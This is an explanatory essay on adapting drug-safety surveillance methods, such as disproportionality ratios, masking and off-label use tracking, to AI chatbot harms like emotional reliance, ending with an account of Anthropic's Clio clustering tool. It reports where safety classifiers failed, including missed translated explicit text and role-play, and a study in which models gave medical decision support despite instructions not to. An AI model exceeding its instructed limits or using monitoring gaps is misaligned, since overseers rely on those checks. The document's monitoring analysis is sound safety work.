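In the Model A example, suppose that 2,000 of the 18,000 reports about other systems are about a popular companion app. People use the app for company, so 380 of its reports mention reliance, and the other systems now have 540 reliance reports in total instead of 180. That is 3% of 18,000, the same share as Model A's, so Model A's PRR falls from 3.0 to 1.0 even though nothing about Model A or its users has changed.

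Drug regulators call this masking. If the analyst removes the companion app, the comparison group has 160 reliance reports out of 16,000, or 1%, and Model A's PRR returns to 3.0. The app's ratio would be about 15.5, so it would rank near the top of any list of alarms. Reviewers might reasonably conclude that reliance is a problem with companion apps and never look at the general-purpose chatbot, where the use is unanticipated.

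An analyst can repeat the calculation without the product that contributes most of the reports about an event. It's best to set the exclusion rule in advance, because someone who keeps trying different exclusions will eventually find one that raises a ratio.

Another approach is to analyse subgroups separately, for instance by age or country. The European Medicines Agency reports that this finds more real reactions with fewer false alarms in large international databases, though perhaps not in small ones. But a narrow subgroup can cause masking too. If nearly everyone in it takes drugs of the same class, an effect those drugs share won't stand out, so the agency suggests analysing the whole population as well.

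The same thing could easily happen with AI. If every major chatbot encourages emotional reliance to about the same degree, each will have a PRR near 1 in a database of chatbot reports, however serious the problem is. Reports about search engines, translation tools and coding assistants would be a more useful comparison, because few people turn to those tools for comfort.

### Why the ratio is not a risk

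The PRR compares shares of reports, so a PRR of 3 does not mean that Model A's users are three times as likely to become emotionally reliant. The ratio can change with the number of other complaints, even if the number of reliant users stays the same. If Model A's provider fixed a billing fault and 1,500 of the 1,940 other complaints never arrived, the 60 reliance reports would make up 12% of the total and the PRR would rise to 12. If the service instead broke down for a day and 4,000 more people complained, the share would fall to 1% and the PRR to 1.0.

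A proper study of a drug's risk would compare people who took it with people who didn't. Tan and colleagues point out that a database of drug reactions contains only people who took a drug, with little information about how many others took it without trouble. Analysts therefore use reports about other drugs as the comparison group. This works tolerably if those drugs are varied and mostly unrelated to the event, a condition that isn't met when masking occurs.

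The ratios are somewhat related to real risks. The European Medicines Agency cites research that found a correlation between disproportionality statistics and relative risks from epidemiological studies. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* calls the correlation weak and notes that the studies concerned known reactions. It also says that many published papers treat the ratios as risks or use them to rank drugs by safety, which one critic named "pharmacovigilance syndrome". To discourage this, specialists call a ratio above the threshold a "signal of disproportionate reporting" and reserve "signal" for a suspicion that also has other support.

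A high ratio doesn't prove that the model caused the problem either. Lonely people might prefer Model A because it is free or has a pleasant voice. Model A would then get more reports about reliance even if it made nobody lonelier.

Reviewers still have to read the reports behind the ratio, especially the written accounts. The FDA omits those accounts from its public files to protect privacy, so outside researchers can calculate a ratio in an afternoon but may need a freedom-of-information request to check it. Chatbot transcripts would be even harder to release.

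### Suicidal thoughts and weight-loss drugs

Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, is one of the GLP-1 receptor agonists, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and weight loss. In July 2023, the European Medicines Agency's safety committee began reviewing reports of suicidal thoughts in people taking these drugs, after Iceland's regulator raised the matter.

The following year, Schoretsanitis and colleagues published a disproportionality analysis of the World Health Organization's global database. They found a statistically significant ROR of 1.45 for suicidal thoughts with semaglutide, but no significant excess with liraglutide, an older drug of the same class.

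Regulators who examined other kinds of evidence, including clinical trials and health records, did not confirm the link. The FDA said in January 2024 that its preliminary evaluation had found no evidence that the drugs cause suicidal thoughts, though it could not rule out a small risk. The European committee concluded in April 2024 that the evidence did not support a causal link. In January 2026, the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts from the labels of GLP-1 drugs for weight loss.

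Several factors that don't appear in a two-by-two table could have raised the ratio even if the drug caused no harm. Depression is more common among people with obesity than in the general population, and news coverage in 2023 may have led patients and doctors to report thoughts that they would otherwise have attributed to something else.

The result also depended on the threshold. *Incretin-Based Drugs for Obesity*, a 2026 study of reports on drugs of this kind, required an ROR above 2 as well as a lower limit above 1, so a ratio of 1.45 would have failed its test. The stricter rule isn't right for every case, because many real harms raise a risk by less than half. The European Medicines Agency advises against setting the threshold for the lower limit above 1 for this reason. The early warning was useful because it prompted regulators to investigate, and it would have done harm only if patients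 or doctors had treated it as proof.

Emotional reliance on chatbots could easily produce a similar sequence, because people who are already depressed or isolated are more likely to seek comfort from one. Drug regulators could use placebo-controlled trials with many thousands of patients, but far fewer experiments are available for AI.

### Finding the users who are most affected

Disproportionality analysis can also compare groups of users instead of products. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether a group accounts for a larger share of the reports about a system than of the system's users. If a group makes up 5% of users and 15% of reports, its share of reports is three times its share of users. The test flags a group when this ratio exceeds a chosen value, β.

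The administrator repeats the test for every group each time a report arrives. An ordinary significance test would be unreliable here because, with enough repetition, a chance result will eventually look significant. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which limit the risk of a false positive no matter how many times they are repeated, and divide the permitted error rate by the number of groups. One version works like a series of small bets against the assumption that the group is not over-represented. It flags the group once the winnings are too large to be plausibly due to luck.

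Over-representation in the reports could still mean only that a group complains more. Dai and colleagues show how to allow for this. Suppose that *b* is the most by which the group's ratio of reports to actual harms could exceed the average ratio. Then:

relative risk of the group ≥ β / *b*

For example, if the test flags a group at β = 1.75, and the group over-reports by at most 25%, its true risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. *b* can't be determined from the reports, so someone has to estimate or assume it.

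They tried the test on the VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, using 29 groups defined by age and sex. With β = 2, three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34, 61 and 69 reports. The last alarm would have come on 28 March 2021, seven weeks before the date by which the US working group of safety experts had noticed the pattern. The test flagged boys aged 12 to 17 in May, when the first vaccine became available to those under 16.

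That is impressive, but Dai and colleagues gave the test only reports that mentioned myocarditis. They acknowledge that an administrator would have needed some other reason, such as published case studies, to look at that illness. The dates are also uncertain. According to the US vaccine committee, American reports began reaching VAERS in April, which is inconsistent with dozens of reports by the end of March.

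Their second trial combined real decisions on 2019 mortgage applications with simulated complaints. They knew which groups lenders had turned down unusually often despite healthy finances, so they could check whether the method flagged the right groups. With β = 1.2, the betting version needed about 400 to 640 complaints on average to raise the alarm, depending on who complained, and the groups it flagged first had true risks of 1.65 to 1.70 times the average. With β = 1.8, it needed about 4,600 to 16,400. A quicker but less rigorous version did badly in one simulation where the applicants with the weakest finances complained most. With β = 1.6, it raised the alarm after 271 complaints on average, about groups whose true risk was only 1.05 times the average.

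For emotional reliance, the obvious groups to test would be teenagers and people who live alone. Suppose teenagers are 5% of a chatbot's users and account for 15% of the reliance reports. If parents are three times as likely as other people to report a problem, their reporting could explain the whole excess, in which case β / *b* would be 1. The administrator would also need to know how many users are teenagers. Many services don't know this reliably, and they are even less likely to know who lives alone.

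### Applying the method to AI reports

No one appears to have published a disproportionality analysis of reports about AI systems, although a company could have run one privately. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) find no agreed way to analyse AI incident data. They propose estimating harm and exposure separately in two periods and comparing the trends.

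In their own case study, they searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found two entries describing two cases for 2024, and 12 entries describing an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases for 2025. Six of the 12 concerned individuals, so nearly all of the 2025 cases must come from the other six, which were reports of safety tests and composite accounts, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. A disproportionality analysis that counted each entry as one report would give a single suicide the same weight as a statement about a very large number of users.

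Disproportionality analysis would be less sensitive than raw counts to growth in use. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns that a rise in AI incident reports may reflect greater risk, wider use or more media attention. If Model A's user base doubles and every kind of complaint doubles with it, the PRR stays at 3.0, so growth alone doesn't cause an alarm, although publicity about one particular harm still would.

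The first obstacle is that the test needs reports about different products in the same database. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues note that reports about high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. A provider that collects its own reports can compare only its own products. That would still be worth doing. OpenAI, for example, could compare complaints about GPT-4o with complaints about its other models.

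Reports also need a shared vocabulary. The European Medicines Agency says that both events and products must be classified before reports can be screened automatically, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) also says that analysing AI incidents across a population requires a common taxonomy and reporting system. Drug regulators have the medical dictionary MedDRA. Without an equivalent for AI, one company might file complaints about reliance under "addiction" and another under "attachment", and the first company's product would have a very high ratio for addiction and none for attachment. The agency treats two terms as synonyms if a person reporting a single case could not reasonably be expected to choose between them, and the same rule would help here.

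Emotional reliance is also hard to compare between products because it is partly a way of using them. Drug reports can include codes for misuse, abuse and overdose, and the agency advises against comparing how often these codes appear for different drugs, because each code describes different circumstances depending on the drug. Similarly, talking to a companion app every night is its intended use, but talking to a tax-advice bot that often would be very strange. It would be better to count outcomes that mean the same thing for every product, such as losing sleep or no longer seeing friends, and to record how the product was used alongside them.

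A real effect can look smaller when analysts don't know which model version a report is about. Suppose 500 of Model A's 2,000 reports are about one update. Of those 500, 45 mention reliance, compared with 15 of the other 1,500. If the analyst can separate the update, 9% of its reports mention reliance compared with 1% of all other reports in the database, which gives a PRR of 9. If reporters write only "Model A", the analyst has to pool all 2,000 reports, of which 3% mention reliance, and the PRR is 3.

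Many people also use more than one AI system. Someone might draft emails with Model A during the day and talk to a companion app at night. If the companion app causes a problem and the report names both systems, counting it under both will make Model A look more suspicious than it is. This will happen often if Model A is popular enough. Drug regulators have the same problem with patients who take several medicines, but they usually have an exact list of those medicines. Reports about AI may not identify the product correctly, because some people probably call every chatbot "ChatGPT".

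The European Medicines Agency suggests watching for sudden rises in the total number of reports about a drug, because they may reflect a change in how people use it, particularly new off-label use. This method does not require sorting reports by type of harm, so it is one of the few statistical warnings that could work for a use nobody has named. However, a successful launch, duplicate reports or a news story can cause the same rise, and the agency acknowledges that researchers have done little to test how well the method works.

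Disproportionality analysis can't begin until someone has named the effect. All of the standard methods require counts of the suspected events (Mukhopadhyay and Markatou, 2025, *SurVigilance*). A complaint form for a chatbot in early 2024 would probably have had boxes for wrong answers, offensive content and billing. Complaints about emotional reliance would have gone under "other", and no ratio would have risen. Before these complaints could be counted, someone would have had to read the ones filed under "other" or find the category elsewhere, for instance in clusters of similar conversations.

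## Tracking what a product is really used for

Prescriptions leave records whether or not anyone complains, so researchers can see new uses of a medicine before anyone reports a harm. Unlike disproportionality analysis, this method doesn't depend on someone first reporting a side effect, but it needs a list of approved uses, such as a drug's label, to compare the records with. Chatbots have no such list, so anyone applying this method to them must first decide what to use instead.

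### Why off-label use is not a fault in itself

American doctors may generally prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use if they judge it medically appropriate, for example when no approved drug exists for the disease or the patient has tried them all, as FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* explains to patients. Doctors have this freedom because the FDA regulates drugs and their makers, while the states regulate doctors, according to *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (Bodie, 2021), a report for the US Congress. A company can face legal action for promoting an off-label use, but a doctor doesn't need permission to prescribe for that use. AstraZeneca, for instance, settled a Texas case in 2018 over claims that it had promoted Seroquel, an antipsychotic with a label for adults, for use in children.

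Off-label use is often good practice. Bodie cites a study of 43 cancer drugs that compared their labels with a guide that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, uses to decide what to pay for. The guide listed 451 accepted uses, of which 56% were off-label, and the researchers rated 91% of those as well accepted. Labels become outdated partly because a manufacturer has to pay for new trials to add a use, and has little reason to do so once doctors already prescribe the drug for it.

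The epilepsy drug tiagabine is a much worse case. US regulators approved it as an addition to other treatment, but it caused seizures when doctors used it as the sole or main treatment. *Automated Detection of Off-Label Drug Use* (Jung, LePendu and colleagues, 2014) reports that off-label uses rose from 20% of the drug's uses in 1998 to 94% in 2004.

It makes more sense for a regulator to look for off-label uses that lack adequate evidence than to try to stop all off-label use. Stopping all of it would have ended a great deal of sound cancer treatment along with the tiagabine. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, used a national survey of doctors to study 160 common drugs. In 2001, 21% of uses were off-label, and 73% of those had little or no scientific support.

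### Surveys and insurance claims

*Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025) gives a more recent estimate. It compares a database of approved uses with answers to a US government survey that asks a representative sample of households which medicines they take and which conditions they have. The data covered 46,770 patients and about 1.6 million prescriptions between 2016 and 2021, and a quarter of the prescriptions were off-label.

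That figure depends heavily on how on-label use is defined. Blankart and Lichtenberg counted a prescription as on-label if the drug was approved for any condition the patient had. When they considered only the condition linked to that particular prescription, the off-label share rose to about 44%. If a patient with both epilepsy and migraine takes the epilepsy drug lamotrigine for the migraine, the prescription is on-label only under the first definition. An AI provider would face the same choice. If it classified accounts by whether they had at least one ordinary use, it would miss a programmer who also talked to the chatbot every night for comfort.

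Insurance claims cover far more people than surveys do, but they often don't record why a doctor prescribed a drug, so analysts have to guess the reason from the diagnosis codes in the patient's file. Wong, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2018) tested the accuracy of these guesses in *Assessing the accuracy of using diagnostic codes from administrative data*. Some family doctors in Quebec used an electronic system that required a reason for every prescription, so Wong and colleagues could compare the stated reasons for 77,700 antidepressant prescriptions with the diagnosis codes in claims and hospital records from the same few days.

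The codes identified only 31% of the prescriptions for anxiety, 27% of those for depression and 5% of those for sleeping problems. An analyst who treated a missing depression code as a sign of off-label use would misclassify nearly three quarters of the prescriptions that doctors wrote for depression. An analyst who relied on the codes to find use for sleeping problems would miss almost all of it.

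Claims and registers may be more useful for showing change. *Prescribing patterns of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists in the Swedish capital region* (Fors, Forslund et al., 2025) linked pharmacy and health records for everyone in the Stockholm region who received a GLP-1 drug such as Ozempic. Between 2019 and 2023, the number of recipients rose from 4.7 to 17.5 per 1,000 inhabitants, and the share of new patients with no recorded diagnosis of diabetes or obesity rose from 8% to 31%.

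A missing diagnosis is only an indirect sign of off-label use. The register leaves out a few private clinics, and online weight-loss clinics were growing rapidly, so some of these patients may have had a diagnosis that the register didn't record. Still, a change that large would justify a closer look. An unplanned use can also harm people other than the user. In November 2023, Sweden's drug regulator asked doctors to keep to the approved uses of the drugs in short supply because it was concerned that patients with diabetes might be unable to get them.

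### Searching medical records

Surveys and claims work best when an analyst already has a drug in mind. Jung and colleagues tried to find off-label uses without choosing any in advance. They searched 9.5 million clinical notes about 1.6 million patients at Stanford's hospital for mentions of 1,602 drugs and 1,475 conditions. They then compared how often each drug and condition appeared in the same patient's notes with how often that would happen by chance.

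Simply counting how often a drug and a condition appear together would be misleading. Many people who take lisinopril for high blood pressure also have diabetes, so lisinopril would look like a diabetes drug. Jung and colleagues therefore ignored a pairing if the patient's notes also mentioned a condition that the drug was already known to treat. They combined the counts with information about how similar each drug was to others used for the same condition, and trained a classifier on known uses. The classifier found 76% of the known uses they had held back for testing, and 96% of the pairs it flagged in that test were correct. They then applied it to every possible pair of drug and condition and narrowed down the results.

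| Step | Pairs remaining |
|---|---|
| Every combination of drug and condition | 2,362,950 |
| Classifier at least 99% confident that doctors use the drug for the condition | 14,174 |
| No match with a known use or a close relative of one | 6,142 |
| At least 10 reports to the FDA mention the use | 766 |
| Medical literature also links the two | 537 |
| Condition is not a side effect of the drug | 466 |
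| Manual check finds no known use that earlier steps had missed | 403 |

One of the 403 was bevacizumab for ovarian cancer, a real use that the method found before the reference databases listed it. A large trial had supported this use, and the European Union had approved it.

But the later filters would be a poor choice for catching harm early. Only 43% of known uses appear even once in the FDA's reports, so requiring ten reports discards many real uses, and a new use can't pass until someone has published something about it. Jung and colleagues, who wanted a short list they could trust, acknowledge this and suggest that someone looking only for dangerous uses might drop the requirement for reports and concentrate on drugs with serious known side effects.

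Finding a pair in the records also doesn't prove that a particular patient received the drug off-label. Chevallier, Letord and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Data Warehousing for Precision in Off-Label Prescription Detection in Psychiatry (PSYHAMM)*, had a psychiatrist check 197 cases that an automated search had flagged at a Paris hospital. The psychiatrist confirmed 101 as off-label. In 76 of the other 96, the patient wasn't taking the drug at the relevant time. Usually the notes mentioned an old prescription, and in three cases a doctor had only considered the drug.

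AI providers should find some of this easier. Chat logs are dated and usually show what the user wanted, so a provider can group conversations by purpose without inferring it from a diagnosis code. Jung and colleagues had unexpected trouble deciding whether a use was already known. Their system flagged alendronic acid for osteopenia as new because the databases listed the drug under osteoporosis, which osteopenia can develop into. An AI provider would have the same difficulty, and it would be worse without an agreed list of known uses.

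### Whether off-label use does more harm

*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2016) followed 46,021 adult patients in Quebec through 151,305 new prescriptions. The researchers used the same prescribing system as Wong and colleagues, so they knew the doctor's reason for each prescription and could see whether the patient had an adverse reaction. About 12% of the prescriptions were off-label. HMP Global Learning Network reported that 81% of those lacked strong evidence.

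| Type of use | Adverse events per 10,000 person-months | Adjusted risk relative to approved use (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 12.5 | 1 |
| Off-label, all | 19.7 | 1.44 (1.30–1.60) |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37–1.72) |
| Off-label with strong evidence | not given in the abstract | 1.10 (0.88–1.38) |

The excess was concentrated in off-label uses without strong evidence. For those with strong evidence, the result is compatible with no extra risk, but also with an increase of up to 38%.

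The study was not a randomised trial, and doctors may turn to off-label drugs for patients who are already in worse health. A commentator in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events* was unsurprised by the results for this reason, and added that trials may have excluded these patients because they were vulnerable. Blankart and Lichtenberg also found that healthier people had fewer off-label prescriptions. But if frailty explained all the extra harm, we would expect a larger excess among patients taking well-supported off-label drugs too. The most reasonable reading is that a lack of supporting evidence is a useful warning sign, and that some of the extra harm would have happened to these patients anyway.

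### What would be the label of a chatbot?

AI companies publish several documents that resemble drug labels. Usage policies list what customers must not do. According to *Do No Harm?* (2026), OpenAI's policy rules out using its models to diagnose health conditions or recommend treatments. Many people ignore such rules. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that general-purpose models come with warnings against using them for clinical decisions, but that the public increasingly uses them for health decisions. A policy can also permit uses that no one has tested, so it is a poor guide to which uses are supported by evidence.

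System cards, which companies publish alongside new models, come closer to a drug label because they report tests and limitations. Ziosi and colleagues describe the adoption of system cards as uneven. A model specification sets out how a provider wants its models to behave. It is useful for judging a reply, but it is not evidence that the model will still behave that way after a user has treated it as a friend for six months.

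The EU's AI Act offers two other candidates, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, according to the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". It seems foreseeable that lonely people would confide in a friendly chatbot.

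The provider writes the intended purpose. If the provider offers help with anything, almost no use falls outside that purpose, and if it names only office work, someone who gets real comfort from the chatbot is misusing it. The Act does cover customers who change a system's purpose. In a hypothetical example from CEE Legal Matters, a company that uses Microsoft's Copilot to screen job applicants, against Microsoft's policy, might take on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. But this rule does little to address emotional reliance, because the Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

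The US rule for medical devices gives less weight to the company's own description. Under eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), intended use means the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. Evidence of that intent can include advertising, the product's design, and the company's knowledge that people use the product for something it neither labels nor advertises. But knowledge alone doesn't establish intent if the device is authorised or exempt and health professionals are using it in the new way. This exception doesn't cover someone talking to a general-purpose chatbot at home, because the chatbot is neither authorised nor exempt and no health professional is involved.

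This rule at least takes account of what people actually do. But it could discourage monitoring, because what a provider learns from its logs might later be used as evidence of intent. The rule also applies only to medical devices. Regulators generally class ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as informational systems, according to *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep*. *Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center* (2025) explains that a general-purpose model doesn't automatically count as a medical device, because the classification depends on intended use.

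Stating a model's intended use doesn't reliably limit what it does, either. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, instructed two popular models to stay within the FDA's rules. Both still readily gave the kind of medical decision support that would require authorisation. The models are now old, but the study shows why an instruction or disclaimer is weak evidence of how a model is actually used.

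### Defining off-label by what the provider tested

A more workable rule would be based on what the provider tested rather than what it intended. A use would count as off-label when no pre-release evaluation covers it. An evaluation covers a use if its test conversations resemble the real ones in purpose and length, it measures the harm the use could plausibly cause, and the provider ran it on the version people are using.

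This definition is broader than that of an unanticipated use, because a provider can anticipate a use and still not test it. Coverage by an evaluation is also a weaker standard than drug approval. The FDA approves a use after deciding that the benefits outweigh the risks, whereas a use is covered once the model has been tested on it, even if the model fails.

Ordinary programming is easy to classify as an on-label use of ChatGPT, because OpenAI's pre-release checks included automated coding tests. Writing software for an insulin pump probably isn't on-label, because a standard coding test doesn't measure whether a subtle mistake would injure a patient.

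Using ChatGPT as a companion was off-label until at least October 2025, when OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. Since then, the tests have partly covered this use. Bodie's examples of off-label prescribing include a drug that researchers tested for eight weeks and doctors then prescribed for long-term use. Similarly, a test that examines separate conversations doesn't cover someone who talks to the model every night for a year.

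Therapy is harder, partly because the products are ambiguous. *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* describes a Character.AI bot that presented itself as a licensed counsellor who had worked in therapy since 1999. A small disclaimer below told users to treat everything it said as fiction. The disclaimer makes no difference under the coverage rule, though a provider could cite it to argue that therapy was never the intended purpose. A test of how a model replies to someone in a suicidal crisis covers the emergency, but finding out whether ten weeks of conversations leave a depressed person better or worse off would take something closer to a clinical trial. Without such a study, using a chatbot as a therapist is off-label, even if each reply is sensible.

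*Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep* found more than 1,000 customised, health-related versions of ChatGPT in OpenAI's public store, which together had been used in over 360,000 conversations. More than half used the title of a health profession in their name or description. Each version has its own instructions, so tests of the underlying model may not cover it.

Providers would have an incentive to define coverage too broadly. For example, a provider could claim that a single test called "emotional conversations" covers grief, loneliness, marriage advice and psychosis. Providers should therefore have to name the test that covers each use and publish enough detail for outsiders to dispute the claim. If a provider can't name a test for a use, that use is off-label.

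### If almost everything is off-label

The obvious objection to this rule is that it makes almost every use of a chatbot off-label, since nobody runs safety tests on uses like writing retirement poems or giving advice about repotting a fern. A category that broad doesn't help an analyst decide which uses to investigate.

The category can only be a starting point. Drug researchers have faced a milder version of the same problem. Jung and colleagues reasoned that a cheap antibiotic with few side effects, used for a rare condition, is less urgent than an expensive drug with severe side effects, used for a common one. They scored their 403 uses for risk and cost, and 28 were high on both. For AI systems, growth, severity and user vulnerability would be better criteria than cost.

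Growth should be measured by the number of people added, because percentages exaggerate the growth of tiny uses. A use that goes from 40 people to 400 in a month has grown tenfold but added only 360 people, while one that goes from 1 million to 1.2 million has exposed another 200,000 people to something untested. The growth in tiagabine's off-label share would have stood out on almost any measure.

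Severity is harder to score. Jung and colleagues based their risk scores on each drug's recorded side effects, and about half of the 1,602 drugs scored zero because the database listed none. Applied to AI, that method would score unstudied uses as safe. It would be better to score the worst plausible outcome, which is embarrassment for someone who uses a chatbot to write a retirement poem but could be suicide for someone whose only company is a chatbot.

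Vulnerability matters because the same use can be harmless for most people and dangerous for a few. In the Quebec study, patients on five to seven drugs were about three times as likely to have an adverse event as those on fewer. The equivalent groups for chatbots might be teenagers and people with a history of psychosis.

These criteria would rank therapy and companionship near the top and ordinary coding low. Companionship would probably have ranked high in 2024 too, because it was growing and attracted lonely people, even though nobody could yet say how much harm it did. But that judgement benefits from hindsight, and someone scoring severity at the time might have seen only friendly conversations and given it a low score. A provider would therefore be wise to examine a few low-ranked uses at random as well.

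## Finding new uses by clustering conversations

Before a provider can rank untested uses, it has to know what they are. Its logs contain the answer, but users send millions of messages a day, many of them private, so no team of analysts could or should read them all. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, has AI models do the reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that groups similar conversations and shows analysts a description of each group. Nobody has to decide beforehand what the groups will be, which is its main advantage over a complaint form or a list of approved uses. (Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, according to Anthropic (2026), in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*.)

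### One conversation, step by step

Suppose the chatbot that the widower first used for probate letters was Claude. One evening he writes that the house is too quiet and asks Claude to keep him company over dinner, as it did the night before. He mentions his late wife, Margaret, and their street in Leeds.

If his conversation falls into Clio's random sample, a small, cheap model extracts attributes that Tamkin and colleagues call facets, such as what the user wants and which language he is writing in. Ordinary code computes some other facets, such as the number of messages. The description of what the user wants can be at most two sentences long and must leave out names, places and other proper nouns. The widower's might be "The user asked for company during dinner and talked about a late spouse." This omits Margaret and Leeds, and it may well also omit the words "again" and "the night before",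 which were the only hint that this is a habit.

Another model converts the summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that work like coordinates. Summaries with similar meanings get similar coordinates. The widower's summary is close to one about someone who can't sleep and wants to chat, and far from one about a Python error.

Clio then groups these points with k-means, a standard algorithm for which the analyst chooses the number of groups, *k*. The algorithm starts with *k* provisional centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points, reassigns the points, and repeats this until the groups settle. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

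total = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the point for conversation *i* and cᵢ is the centre of its group. *k* can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps its exact values secret because spammers could use them to estimate how much coordinated activity would go undetected.

A more capable model writes a name and a two-sentence description for each group. It reads 50 summaries from the group and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, so that the name distinguishes the group from its neighbours. The widower's group might be named "Keep the user company during evenings alone". Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts, and a further check removes descriptions that contain private information.

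That still leaves thousands of groups, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It first gathers similar groups into neighbourhoods of about 40. A model then proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates, assigns every group to a category and renames the categories to fit their contents. The widower's group might go under "Provide emotional support", and that category under "Give personal advice". Analysts can browse the result as a tree or a map and colour it by language, growth or other attributes.

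### How accurate Clio was in 2024

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had a model write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio grouped the conversations and assigned each group to one of the 20 topics. It matched 94% of the conversations to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a second set about harmful topics, such as drug manufacturing, accuracy was 84%.

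This was easier than finding a new use, because Clio had the list of 20 topics when it made the final assignment and there were nearly 1,000 conversations per topic on average. When Clio generated its own top-level categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". An analyst looking for new political uses would probably not open that category.

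Staff also manually checked the summaries of 200 real conversations, half of which Anthropic's safety tools had flagged, and found that 96% of the summaries were accurate. The main fault was omitting some topics from long conversations that covered several. About 3% of the conversations in an average group did not clearly belong there.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, including $45 for the summaries. They assumed that conversations averaged about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), so a sample of longer conversations would cost more.

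All these figures are for 2024 models, and Anthropic does not appear to have published newer ones. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), which gives guidance to outside researchers, still refers to the 2024 checks. It warns against citing them to support groups based on a user's emotional state, because the original tests covered only topics. The 94% figure therefore does not show that Clio can distinguish lonely users from talkative ones. Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of conversations on Claude's website span several topics, but Clio puts each conversation in only one group. If the widower asks for help with a spreadsheet and then talks about his wife for an hour, Clio may group the conversation with others about spreadsheets.

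### Searching for unknown risks

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Its staff knew that their tests could not have covered every risk, so they ran Clio on a large sample of computer-use conversations. Tamkin and colleagues report that the safety team used the results to refine its safeguards and act against some accounts, but they give no example of an unexpected risk.

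Before the US election that November, a model selected conversations related to US politics or voting, and Clio grouped them. Most of the groups that Tamkin and colleagues describe were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Staff looked more closely at the suspicious ones, in some cases by running Clio again or reading a limited number of conversations, and removed some accounts. Most of the activity behind these removals was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules already prohibited. The search is therefore better evidence that Clio helps enforce existing rules than that it finds unknown harms.

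A case of search-engine spam is more convincing. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but when staff investigated the accounts, they found that someone was coordinating them. A filter that judges one conversation at a time could not have found this. Such a filter would also miss emotional reliance, where the pattern is spread across one person's conversations rather than across many accounts.

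Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers, the automated filters that flag harmful conversations. A model scored 500,000 conversations from 1 (not concerning) to 5 (extremely concerning). For each group of similar conversations, Tamkin and colleagues compared the average score with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the disagreements were more useful. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group involving unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

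This comparison can reveal a gap only if the concern score is accurate. The scoring instructions give a friendly chat about favourite books or films as the example of a 1, and a conversation involving potential self-harm as the example of a 4. The widower's dinner conversation is a friendly chat, so it would probably score 1 or 2, and nothing in it would trigger the safety classifiers. Because the two methods would agree, an analyst who looked only at disagreements would never see his group.

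### How a cluster becomes a signal

A cluster of conversations with lonely people becomes a signal only if its share of traffic grows, or if the use is concentrated among users of one model version, language or feature in a way that suggests a cause.

Suppose a provider samples 250,000 conversations in the first week of March and finds that in 250 of them (0.10%) the user mainly wants company. In the last week of April, a sample of the same size contains 400 such conversations (0.16%). The standard error of the difference is about 0.01 percentage points, so the rise of 0.06 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. These are true rates because the provider knows how many conversations it sampled, but they measure use rather than harm.

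But the analyst should not take the two counts directly from two runs of Clio. Anthropic warns that even two runs on the same data will produce different groups. The April cluster might be larger only because it includes some conversations about grief that were in other clusters in March. Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using the clusters to understand what each category contains.

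The cluster is mainly useful for suggesting a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the user mainly want company?" An analyst can then have a model answer that question for each conversation in both samples. If the provider still has older conversations, she can apply the question to those too and find out when the growth began, whereas a drug regulator can't add a question to complaint forms that were filled in last year.

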